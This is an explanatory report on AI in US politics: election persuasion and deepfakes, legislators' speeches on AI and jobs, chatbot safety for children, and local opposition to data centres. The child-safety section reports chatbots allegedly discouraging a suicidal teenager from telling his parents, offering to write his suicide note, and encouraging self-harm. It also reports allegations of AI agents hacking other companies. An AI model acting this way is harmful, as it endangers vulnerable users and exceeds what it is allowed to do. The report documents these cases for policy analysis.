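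In a separate experiment published in *Nature*, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). A person can feel slightly warmer towards a candidate and still vote for the opponent, so this doesn't mean that 3.9% of them would have switched their vote.

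It is hard to say how much of this would happen in a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to start talking to its chatbot and keep talking. But participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, and they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. The most advanced models in the study date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well be more persuasive.

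These results weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about cost. Without AI, one forged clip would cost a few hundred dollars, but nine-minute conversations with 100,000 voters would take human campaigners 15,000 hours.

### An influence campaign that OpenAI disclosed

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets were publishing them. AI companies can disclose only the campaigns they catch on their own systems, so their reports would miss an operation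 that ran an open model on its own computers.

Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real may therefore get a wrong answer.

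### What the deepfake laws leave out

When politicians talk about AI and misinformation, they may mean any of three dangers, and a typical state deepfake law covers only the first.

| Danger | Example | Does a typical state deepfake law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A forged clip | A realistic ad shows a candidate defacing a Bible | Yes, near an election, but usually a disclaimer is enough |
| An accidental falsehood | A chatbot gives a voter the wrong election date | No |
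| Mass persuasion and the loss of shared facts | Chatbots argue groups of voters into incompatible beliefs, or people dismiss a real recording as AI-made | No, unless someone also uses a forged clip |

The Delphi panel ranked false information among its five most severe risks, and disinformation and the loss of consensus reality among its top five concerns. These categories are much broader than deepfakes. Election interference counted as only a minor harm on the panel's scale, so a law that stopped every election deepfake would not address most of what these experts fear.

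Convincing fakes may add to a larger problem by giving people more reason to doubt real recordings. Politicians can exploit that doubt by claiming that genuine but embarrassing footage is AI-made, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Disclaimers help only a little, because a clip without one may still be fake.

Between January and July 2024, 14 states passed rules on deepfakes, but there was very little new policy on how officials use AI to run elections, or on how others might use it to attack election security or suppress votes (Brennan Center, 2024). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that focusing on the misuse of AI in elections can divert attention from other harms, and that alarmist talk could reduce trust in democracy. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the technology moves too fast for legislators, who will be dealing with "yesterday's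 problems" (The American Prospect, *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, 2026).

Legislators would probably find it even harder to regulate persuasion. Montana could not enforce its law against one committee's altered photographs, and a chatbot that argues for a candidate with mostly accurate claims looks much more like ordinary political speech than those photographs do. Accidental errors may be easier to reduce, because a company can test its chatbot's answers about voting and send people to election officials when the answers are unreliable. In the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering election questions, while their competitor Perplexity kept answering them.

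## Job losses in the debates of 33 parliaments

Far more Americans than AI experts told Pew that they were highly concerned about AI taking jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave*, by Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg, measures how often legislators talk about AI and jobs and what they want to do about it, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. When speakers described AI as a threat to work, they talked mostly about lost jobs and income. But more than half of the responses that legislators proposed were to invest in AI or get more people and companies to use it.

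### How the researchers found and coded the speeches

The 33 parliaments include those of the US, Britain, India, Kenya, Argentina and Taiwan. The researchers chose countries whose official records they could split into individual speeches, so the sample isn't random. They concentrated on floor debates in lower houses, so the American speeches come from the House of Representatives and not from the Senate or committee hearings.

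The researchers first searched the speeches with multilingual lists of terms for AI and automation, which produced 19,411 matches. They kept the lists broad because they could remove irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any the search missed. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work. Of these, 3,076 made the link directly, for example by discussing wages or the monitoring of staff. The rest made a looser connection, such as a remark about productivity.

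The researchers also had Gemini label whether each speaker presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and which of four kinds of response the speaker favoured. If a legislator said that AI would put call-centre staff out of work, and that the government should pay for retraining and make employers consult unions, the speech would count under threat, training and regulation. The researchers didn't tell Gemini which party a speaker belonged to, although some speeches probably revealed it.

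To check the coding, one person labelled 538 speeches by hand. Gemini's labels matched that person's in 97.8% of cases on whether a speech concerned AI and work. The researchers assessed the finer labels with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found, and has a maximum of 1. Gemini scored 0.89 on threats and opportunities and 0.88 on responses. A second person labelled 190 deliberately difficult speeches, where agreement on relevance fell to 85.8% and the F1 score for responses fell to 0.83. Errors of this size could hide a small difference between two similar parties, but they couldn't explain a gap between 2% and 55%.

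### What legislators proposed

AI and work is still a minor topic in parliament. Legislators linked AI to work in 18.0% of their speeches about AI in 2023 and 33.8% in early 2026. Speeches about AI also became more common, so the share of all speeches that linked AI to work tripled from about 0.19% to 0.57%, or roughly one speech in 175.

Job displacement and insecure income made up 53.1% of what speakers said about threats. Control over workers, such as supervision by software, made up 19.5%, falling behind in the AI economy 14.8%, and skills gaps 12.5%. The researchers used a computer to group speech summaries into topics and then chose the topic names, so these figures are rougher than those for the four responses.

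| Response | Examples | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Infrastructure, help for companies adopting AI, a national AI strategy | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Limits on surveillance, a say for workers, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining employees, AI lessons in schools | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

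Even the regulation category is only partly about jobs. Its largest topic was protection for copyright, the media and creative work (36.1%), ahead of safeguards against displacement (27.2%). Those safeguards made up about 6% of all the responses legislators proposed, or roughly 320 mentions in 33 parliaments over more than three years. Retraining for employees made up about 9%, and compensation came up 125 times. These three measures, the ones aimed most directly at people who might lose their jobs, account for less than a fifth of the total.

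### How parties differ

Parties of every kind gave the topic similar amounts of attention, but they disagreed about what AI would do to workers.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% of speeches mention a threat, under a third an opportunity | Regulation |
| Greens | Lean towards threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
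| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats, radical right | 80–86% mention an opportunity, about a third a threat | Enablement |

The percentages cover only speeches that took a clear view, and a speech could mention both a threat and an opportunity.

Most surprisingly, radical-right parties talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do. Earlier research found that workers whose jobs machines might take are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, which gives those parties an obvious reason to campaign against automation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties fit new issues into the language they already use. A party that talks about national strength can more easily warn against falling behind in AI than call for workplace regulation. This explanation is plausible, but a count of speeches can't show why the parties chose this position.

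Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. This may be partly because ministers have to answer for economic growth. Differences between party families were larger than the gap between government and opposition. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy leaned more towards presenting AI as a threat, while those in the US, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards opportunity.

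### Senator Sanders's estimate of nearly 100 million lost jobs

The best-known American warning about AI and jobs came from Bernie Sanders, whose speeches are not counted because he sits in the Senate. In October 2025 he released the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. That is more than half of the country's roughly 170 million workers.

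Sanders's staff got the number by giving ChatGPT the federal government's job descriptions for the whole economy and asking it to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform.

| Occupation | Jobs replaced | Share of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.3 million | 89% |
| Customer service representatives | 2.5 million | 83% |
| Registered nurses | 1.3 million | 40% |
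| Truck drivers | 1.0 million | 47% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.0 million | 64% |
| Software developers | 0.9 million | 54% |

The staff wrote that nobody knows what will happen and that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They called the result "one potential future" in which companies automate aggressively. But they put the number in the report's title without these caveats.

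Critics on both the right and the left attacked the method. *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, objected to asking ChatGPT at all. It also criticised the staff for relying on a government ranking of the complexity of each occupation's tasks and assuming that simple tasks are easier to automate. That assumption is a serious weakness, because serving food is simple for a person but hard for a robot, while AI already writes a great deal of software. A job also consists of many tasks, and a company that automates half of them may keep the worker to do the rest.

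The LPE Project's left-wing article *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* argued that Sanders was repeating the AI industry's hype and that politicians should worry instead about a speculative bubble in AI investment.

Will Rinehart of AEI, a free-market think tank, compared Sanders's estimate with normal turnover. Americans leave or lose 4 to 6 million jobs in a typical month, or 480 to 720 million over a decade, so 100 million would be about a fifth of the total or less. The comparison is weakened by the fact that most jobs people leave still exist and someone else fills them, while the jobs in the estimate would disappear. Rinehart has a stronger objection, based on his earlier finding that a small change of method between two well-known studies cut the estimated share of jobs at risk from 47% to 9%.

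A more recent forecast is far lower. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs that AI could displace up to 9% of workers. In June, Briggs had put that share at about 15 million people over a decade, less than a sixth of Sanders's number. His forecast also depends on a large assumption, that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. A year earlier, Briggs and a colleague had estimated that 6% to 7% of workers could be displaced.

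### Has AI reduced employment?

By late 2026, economists had found little sign that AI was reducing total employment, but fairly good evidence that some employers were hiring fewer people for jobs AI can do. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026), uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations had risen from 100 to 105, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen from 100 to about 85.

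This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment fell mostly where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates, two of the most common alternative explanations.

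Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), researchers at Denmark's central bank, found something similar in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* by comparing each firm's employment with its pre-2023 trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had started using AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms that reported no AI use. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and again from less hiring. Large adopters moved staff out of exposed occupations but kept total headcount on trend. The small adopters may have taken up AI because they already planned to stay small, so the researchers don't call the effect causal either. They also found that these small firms employed too few people to affect total Danish employment.

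Other economists have looked for an effect on unemployment and found none. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job. In October, Yale's Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

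These results can all be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured but not to unemployment. But economists disagree about the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study in which job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of that November. It also describes a study in which unemployment rose *less* among workers in more exposed occupations.

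Layoff counts are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has eliminated. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, roughly 0.1 percent of the jobs that Rinehart says Americans leave or lose. The count omits vacancies that companies decided not to fill, and it may include layoffs that had more to do with poor sales. Monthly figures also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

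The larger disagreement is about what happens next. Briggs found that companies have historically automated work when the economy slowed. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good years, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. Briggs therefore expects most AI layoffs to come in the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that sceptics think bosses keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. The labour-market analyst Guy Berger takes a middle position in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026). He expects painful disruption in particular occupations, spread over years or decades, but no lasting mass unemployment.

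### Whether faster adoption protects workers

Legislators who describe AI as a threat to work mostly mean job loss, yet the most common proposals would speed up AI adoption, which might cause those losses. Critics can fairly call this a mismatch, and the Delphi panel's estimate gives them some support. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with safeguards. Chueri and Törnberg also cite research in which members of the public favoured slowing or regulating the technology. They do not conclude that parliaments disagree with voters, because the studies of voters cover different countries and years.

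However, the mismatch appears mostly in parliaments as a whole, not in individual speakers' views. Legislators who called AI a threat leaned strongly towards regulation, while the larger group who called it an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. The lack of interest in compensation is also easier to understand if AI has not yet put many people out of work, and Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could change it.

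Supporters of investment reply that growth protects workers, because more productive companies can pay higher wages and a growing economy creates new jobs for people who lose old ones. ITIF makes a similar argument against Sanders. Others favor training. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of Sanders's committee, said at a hearing the week Sanders's report came out that Americans needed training to stay competitive, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources.

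Briggs's evidence supports the argument about growth up to a point, since automation eliminated relatively few jobs while the economy was healthy. But no government can rule out a recession, and if layoffs come during one, workers will need unemployment insurance when growth no longer protects them. Sanders's staff want to expand that insurance now, and point out that it worked badly when tens of millions of Americans lost their jobs in the pandemic. They also want a 32-hour week without loss of pay, which Chueri and Törnberg would count as compensation too. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One bad month isn't a recession, but a long recession would test both sides' arguments.

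Retraining for employees and unemployment insurance would do little for the young people in the American payroll data, the group with the clearest losses so far. Companies retrain people they already employ, and unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job, but most of these young people never got one. Lessons in AI at school or university might help them, but only if employers still want beginners, so a subsidy for hiring beginners would address the problem more directly.

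## Chatbots and the safety of children

Political parties tend to disagree about AI and jobs, but American Republicans and Democrats have both taken up the issue of the harm that chatbots may do to children. They did so after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide and their parents sued the companies.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. Adam Raine died in April 2025 at 16. His parents didn't know he was suicidal until they looked through his phone after his death and found long conversations with ChatGPT. His father, Matthew, says the chatbot discouraged Adam from seeking his parents' help and offered to write his suicide note, according to an NPR report that a Delphi panelist quoted to Saeri and colleagues. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Google is helping write AI chatbot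 safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

Congress discussed the problem at two hearings in September 2025. The first, in a House health subcommittee, was about AI in health care generally, but members of both parties brought up press reports of young people who had confided in chatbots and then become isolated or died. A witness from the American Psychological Association asked for age-appropriate safeguards and a federal privacy law. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, suggested ways to oversee AI in health care, such as requiring organisations that take part in Medicare to monitor AI tools after adopting them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers air concerns about risks of AI chatbots for mental health support*, the lawmakers proposed no concrete framework, and the only bill a member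 mentioned was about Medicare coverage for AI devices. Two weeks later, Matthew Raine told a Senate hearing that he and his wife believed Adam's death was avoidable.

### State laws on companion chatbots

In October 2025, California passed one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It requires companies that run them to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

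In 2026, legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 bills about chatbots, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). A Michigan bill that has passed one chamber covers age checks, harmful content, humanlike or emotional design, and features that keep users engaged. In June, New York's legislature unanimously passed a bill to ban companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026)).

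Which products a law on companion chatbots covers depends on how it defines a companion. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant, so a law covering only products sold as companions might not have applied to his conversations. McQue reports that Google and other companies are helping to write state chatbot laws while trying to exempt some of their key products.

Other critics think the states are overreacting. Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by ITIF, the pro-innovation think tank that criticised Sanders's jobs estimate. Ambrose argues that many bills copy ineffective rules for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and would deprive children of useful tools, and instead prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented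 harms. This position still allows quite a lot of regulation, since a chatbot's poor response to a suicidal teenager is a documented harm.

### Bills in Congress

The House and the Senate have each advanced a package on children's online safety. Both packages are mostly about social media but include some rules for chatbots. *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the House's KIDS Act, and *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes the Senate package, which includes the Kids Online Safety Act.

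| | House package | Senate package |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 267–117 in the full House, June 2026 | Unanimous in committee, August 2026 |
| Rules for chatbots | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Privacy safeguards, and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use |
| Legal duty on online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors | No | Yes |

Senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. On chatbots, the criticism seems fair. Adam Raine presumably knew that ChatGPT wasn't a person, and a disclosure that it was an AI would not have changed what it told him. Forty-four state attorneys general also warned that the House bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, although the bill's supporters say it sets only a minimum.

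The committee's vote sent the Kids Online Safety Act to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), but the full Senate had apparently not voted on it by early December. An earlier version never became law, even though the Senate passed it 91–3 in 2024.

Bipartisan Senate bills deal more directly with what chatbots do. John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework partly because children rely on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A bill from Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Jon Husted, a Republican, would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

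Civil-liberties groups object to some of these measures. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, accepts that Congress should examine how children use AI but opposes a bill that would set the same rules for every household. Privacy advocates also worry that age checks would make people hand over more personal information.

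### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and private plaintiffs had already filed dozens of suits.

Eight states suing OpenAI allege that the company designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate, and that the chatbot then encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)).

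They are suing under consumer-protection laws and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. A state that sues over deception generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which helps when the cause is hard to prove. Such suits can also change products without a new law. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

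OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. All of the states' allegations may date from before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But the watchdog group Common Sense Media tested the new version and said in October that some of its protections don't work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers.

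The suits also cover a much larger danger. The states accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies, and Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". In these cases, at least, concern about harm to children did not keep officials from raising catastrophic risk in the same documents.

### What researchers know about the harm

In a Pew survey in autumn 2025, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, and about three in ten used them every day. Many probably just want help with homework, so these figures don't show how many depend on a chatbot emotionally.

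*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, describes teenagers who repeatedly used companion chatbots and reported failed attempts to stop, lost sleep, missed schoolwork and worse relationships. One withdrew from a friend because of heavy use of Character.AI. Children also told chatbots secrets that they would not tell their parents, and teachers worried that a child might report abuse to a chatbot instead of to an adult who could intervene. But children told researchers that chatbots were not appropriate for life-threatening situations or for problems that called for human emotional support.

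*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. It describes how users can become attached to a source of support that is always available, and then substitute it for other people. However, people who post about relying too much on a chatbot are unlikely to be typical users.

The best-known figure on emotional attachment to chatbots comes from OpenAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company found signs of potentially heightened attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 150,000 people for every 100 million. The figure covers users of all ages, so the share among teenagers could be quite different. Attachment is also milder than emotional dependence, which in the report involves intense craving and an unhealthy pattern of submission.

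Researchers have also found that some companion chatbots responded to messages about self-harm with taunts, or continued the conversation without properly addressing suicidal thoughts. Researchers who analysed 35,390 excerpts from conversations with the companion chatbot Replika found verbal abuse, harassment and content related to self-harm. Users had chosen to share these excerpts, so the study can't show how often such replies occur. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that such evidence also doesn't show that a chatbot caused anyone to harm themselves later.

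Causation is hard to establish even in individual cases. If about two-thirds of teenagers use chatbots, about two-thirds of teenagers who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots had no effect. The conversations on Adam Raine's phone are much stronger evidence than use alone, because they contain the chatbot's replies to a boy in crisis. They give good reason to think ChatGPT made things worse, but nobody can know whether he would have lived without it.

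Studies of dependence have a similar problem. People who use chatbots heavily show more signs of emotional dependence, but lonely teenagers may also be more likely to use them heavily. To learn whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers for months or years, and few have. Some people may also benefit, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early research on therapeutic uses. The overall effect of chatbots on young people's mental health is therefore unknown, although some individual failures are well documented.

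### Why experts rank the danger low

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the Delphi panel's top concerns but only twentieth of 24 risks by severity. The severity ranking may differ from political priorities because legislators give too much weight to identifiable victims with grieving parents, or because the panel's scale, which focuses on mass deaths and huge losses, undercounts grave harm to individuals.

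The ranking is weaker evidence for either view than it seems, because this category isn't specifically about children. It also includes people who trust AI in a medical emergency, and one panelist applied it to lawyers who had filed briefs containing invented cases. Panelists also raised suicide under other categories. The panelist who quoted the report about Adam Raine did so when rating competitive dynamics, arguing that competition pushes companies to make chatbots say whatever keeps users talking. Another, rating the loss of human agency, gave severe harm a 10% chance, partly because of a possible rise in suicides among young people. A chatbot's encouragement of self-harm could also count as toxic content. The ranking therefore doesn't show where the experts would have placed harm to children from chatbots if it had been a separate category.

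The scale gives a single death far more weight than a simple count of lives would. One death is enough for level 3 of 5, a hundred deaths reach level 4, and more than a million reach level 5. In an average severity score, one teenager's death therefore counts three-fifths as much as the deaths of more than a million people.

Although the complaint about the scale is wrong about suicide, it is right about dependence, because the scale does not capture much of the harm that researchers have found among teenagers who depend on chatbots. If a girl can't stop using a companion chatbot, sleeps badly and loses her friends, her case would reach only level 2, even if it counted as a serious injury. A million such cases would also stay at level 2, because only deaths move physical harm any higher.

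Members of Congress cited press reports and heard from bereaved parents before researchers had much long-term evidence, and the state bills soon followed. This timing gives some support to the view that politicians respond too strongly to identifiable victims, but it shows only what prompted legislators to act. Critics can't show that legislators overreacted without a good estimate of how much harm chatbots do to children, and nobody has one.

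Legislators also have reasons to protect children that don't depend on the number of victims. Adolescents are especially susceptible to influence, as the American Psychological Association's witness told the House, and the law already protects them from risks that it lets adults take. A state doesn't need to know how many teenagers have died before it requires a chatbot to direct a suicidal child to a person who can help. A ban for everyone under 18 needs better evidence, because it would also affect the many teenagers who have come to no harm.

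## Data centres: local opposition and expert concern

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, became a major issue in the 2026 US midterm elections. According to *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026), state leaders of both parties were offering companies incentives to build them as recently as late 2025. Voters who dislike chatbots have few ways to stop them, but anyone can oppose a data centre by signing a petition or going to a planning meeting.

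### The midterm campaign

Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026, and developers went deeper into the countryside to find land. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes how this expansion united conservative farmers and ranchers with left-leaning environmental groups. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter, an environmental group challenged the permits for its wells. A Republican water-rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family ran for the county commission and said local farmers were worried about their water.

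On 3 November, voters in ten states decided about 40 local measures on data centres. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, and 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of these towns already had organised opponents, and the 77% is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

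Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Yet data centres weren't among the top issues for most voters, and candidates often raised them as part of a broader argument about the cost of living. Of the 34 winners in governors' races called by the time the article was published, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. One of the 12, the Wisconsin Democrat David Crowley, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him. President Trump, by contrast, said that if he were a mayor or governor he would want a large data centre for the jobs and taxes.

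By March, more than 100 communities had already imposed data centre moratoriums and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

In September the US House passed a bill on electricity costs with support from both parties. Merino's *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs* (2026) describes its aim as making data centres cover those costs. But News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that the bill forces state regulators only to *consider* such a requirement, so a state could still reject it.

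### What the polls found

In the October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the US, and even more opposed building them in their own community. The level of national opposition suggests that many people object to more than having one nearby. Gallup had found in the spring that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

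The most detailed poll on the environment, by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, surveyed 3,424 adults in July. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) give the results by party in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

| AP-NORC, July 2026 | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about AI's environmental impact | 53% | About two-thirds | About half | About 4 in 10 |
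| Would require data centres to use clean energy | About two-thirds | About 8 in 10 | – | 56% |
| Would limit the number of new data centres | About 6 in 10 | Most | – | Most |

The 53% was up from 41% in 2025, mainly because of an increase among Democrats. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60% (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). The parties differ much more on the environment in general than on limiting data centre construction, which suggests that many Republicans want limits for non-environmental reasons.

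Only about three in ten adults were as concerned about meat production or air travel. That gap is hard to justify by current emissions. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization attributes about 12% of human greenhouse-gas emissions to livestock, while the International Energy Agency has estimated that generating electricity for data centres produces about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. But data centres are growing much faster than cattle herds.

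### Electricity

Data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A forecast from the same laboratory, cited by Ramakrishnan and Sanders, puts the share at up to 11.8% by 2030. The share varies widely by state. In Virginia, it was about a quarter in 2023, according to an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute.

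Suppose a large new data centre has a capacity of one gigawatt, or 1 million kilowatts, and runs at 80% of that on average. A year has 8,760 hours, and an average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year.

- Annual use: 1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 7.0 billion kWh
- Household equivalent: 7.0 billion ÷ 10,500 ≈ 667,000 households

Erik Nordman, who directs Michigan State University's Institute of Public Utilities, told the Associated Press that one data centre can need as much infrastructure as some entire states. Vermont's electricity use, about 5.5 billion kWh a year, supports his comparison. The federal moratorium bill includes a threshold of 20 megawatts. On the same assumptions, a site that size would use as much electricity as about 13,000 households.

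Campaigners tend to quote the higher forecasts. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter for supporters to send to lawmakers, predicts that data centres' energy demand will triple by 2028. The Berkeley laboratory forecast in 2024 that it would grow to between 1.8 and 3.3 times its 2023 level by then, so tripling is possible but near the top of the range.

### Household bills

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. For example, a utility that spends $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kWh would charge 10 cents per kWh to cover its costs. Suppose a data centre then buys another 500 million kWh a year, and everyone pays the same rate. If serving it adds $30 million to the utility's costs, the price falls to 8.7 cents because the data centre helps pay for the existing grid. If it adds $80 million, for new power lines and scarce generating capacity, the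 price rises to 12 cents. Regulators can avoid that rise by making the data centre pay the whole $80 million.

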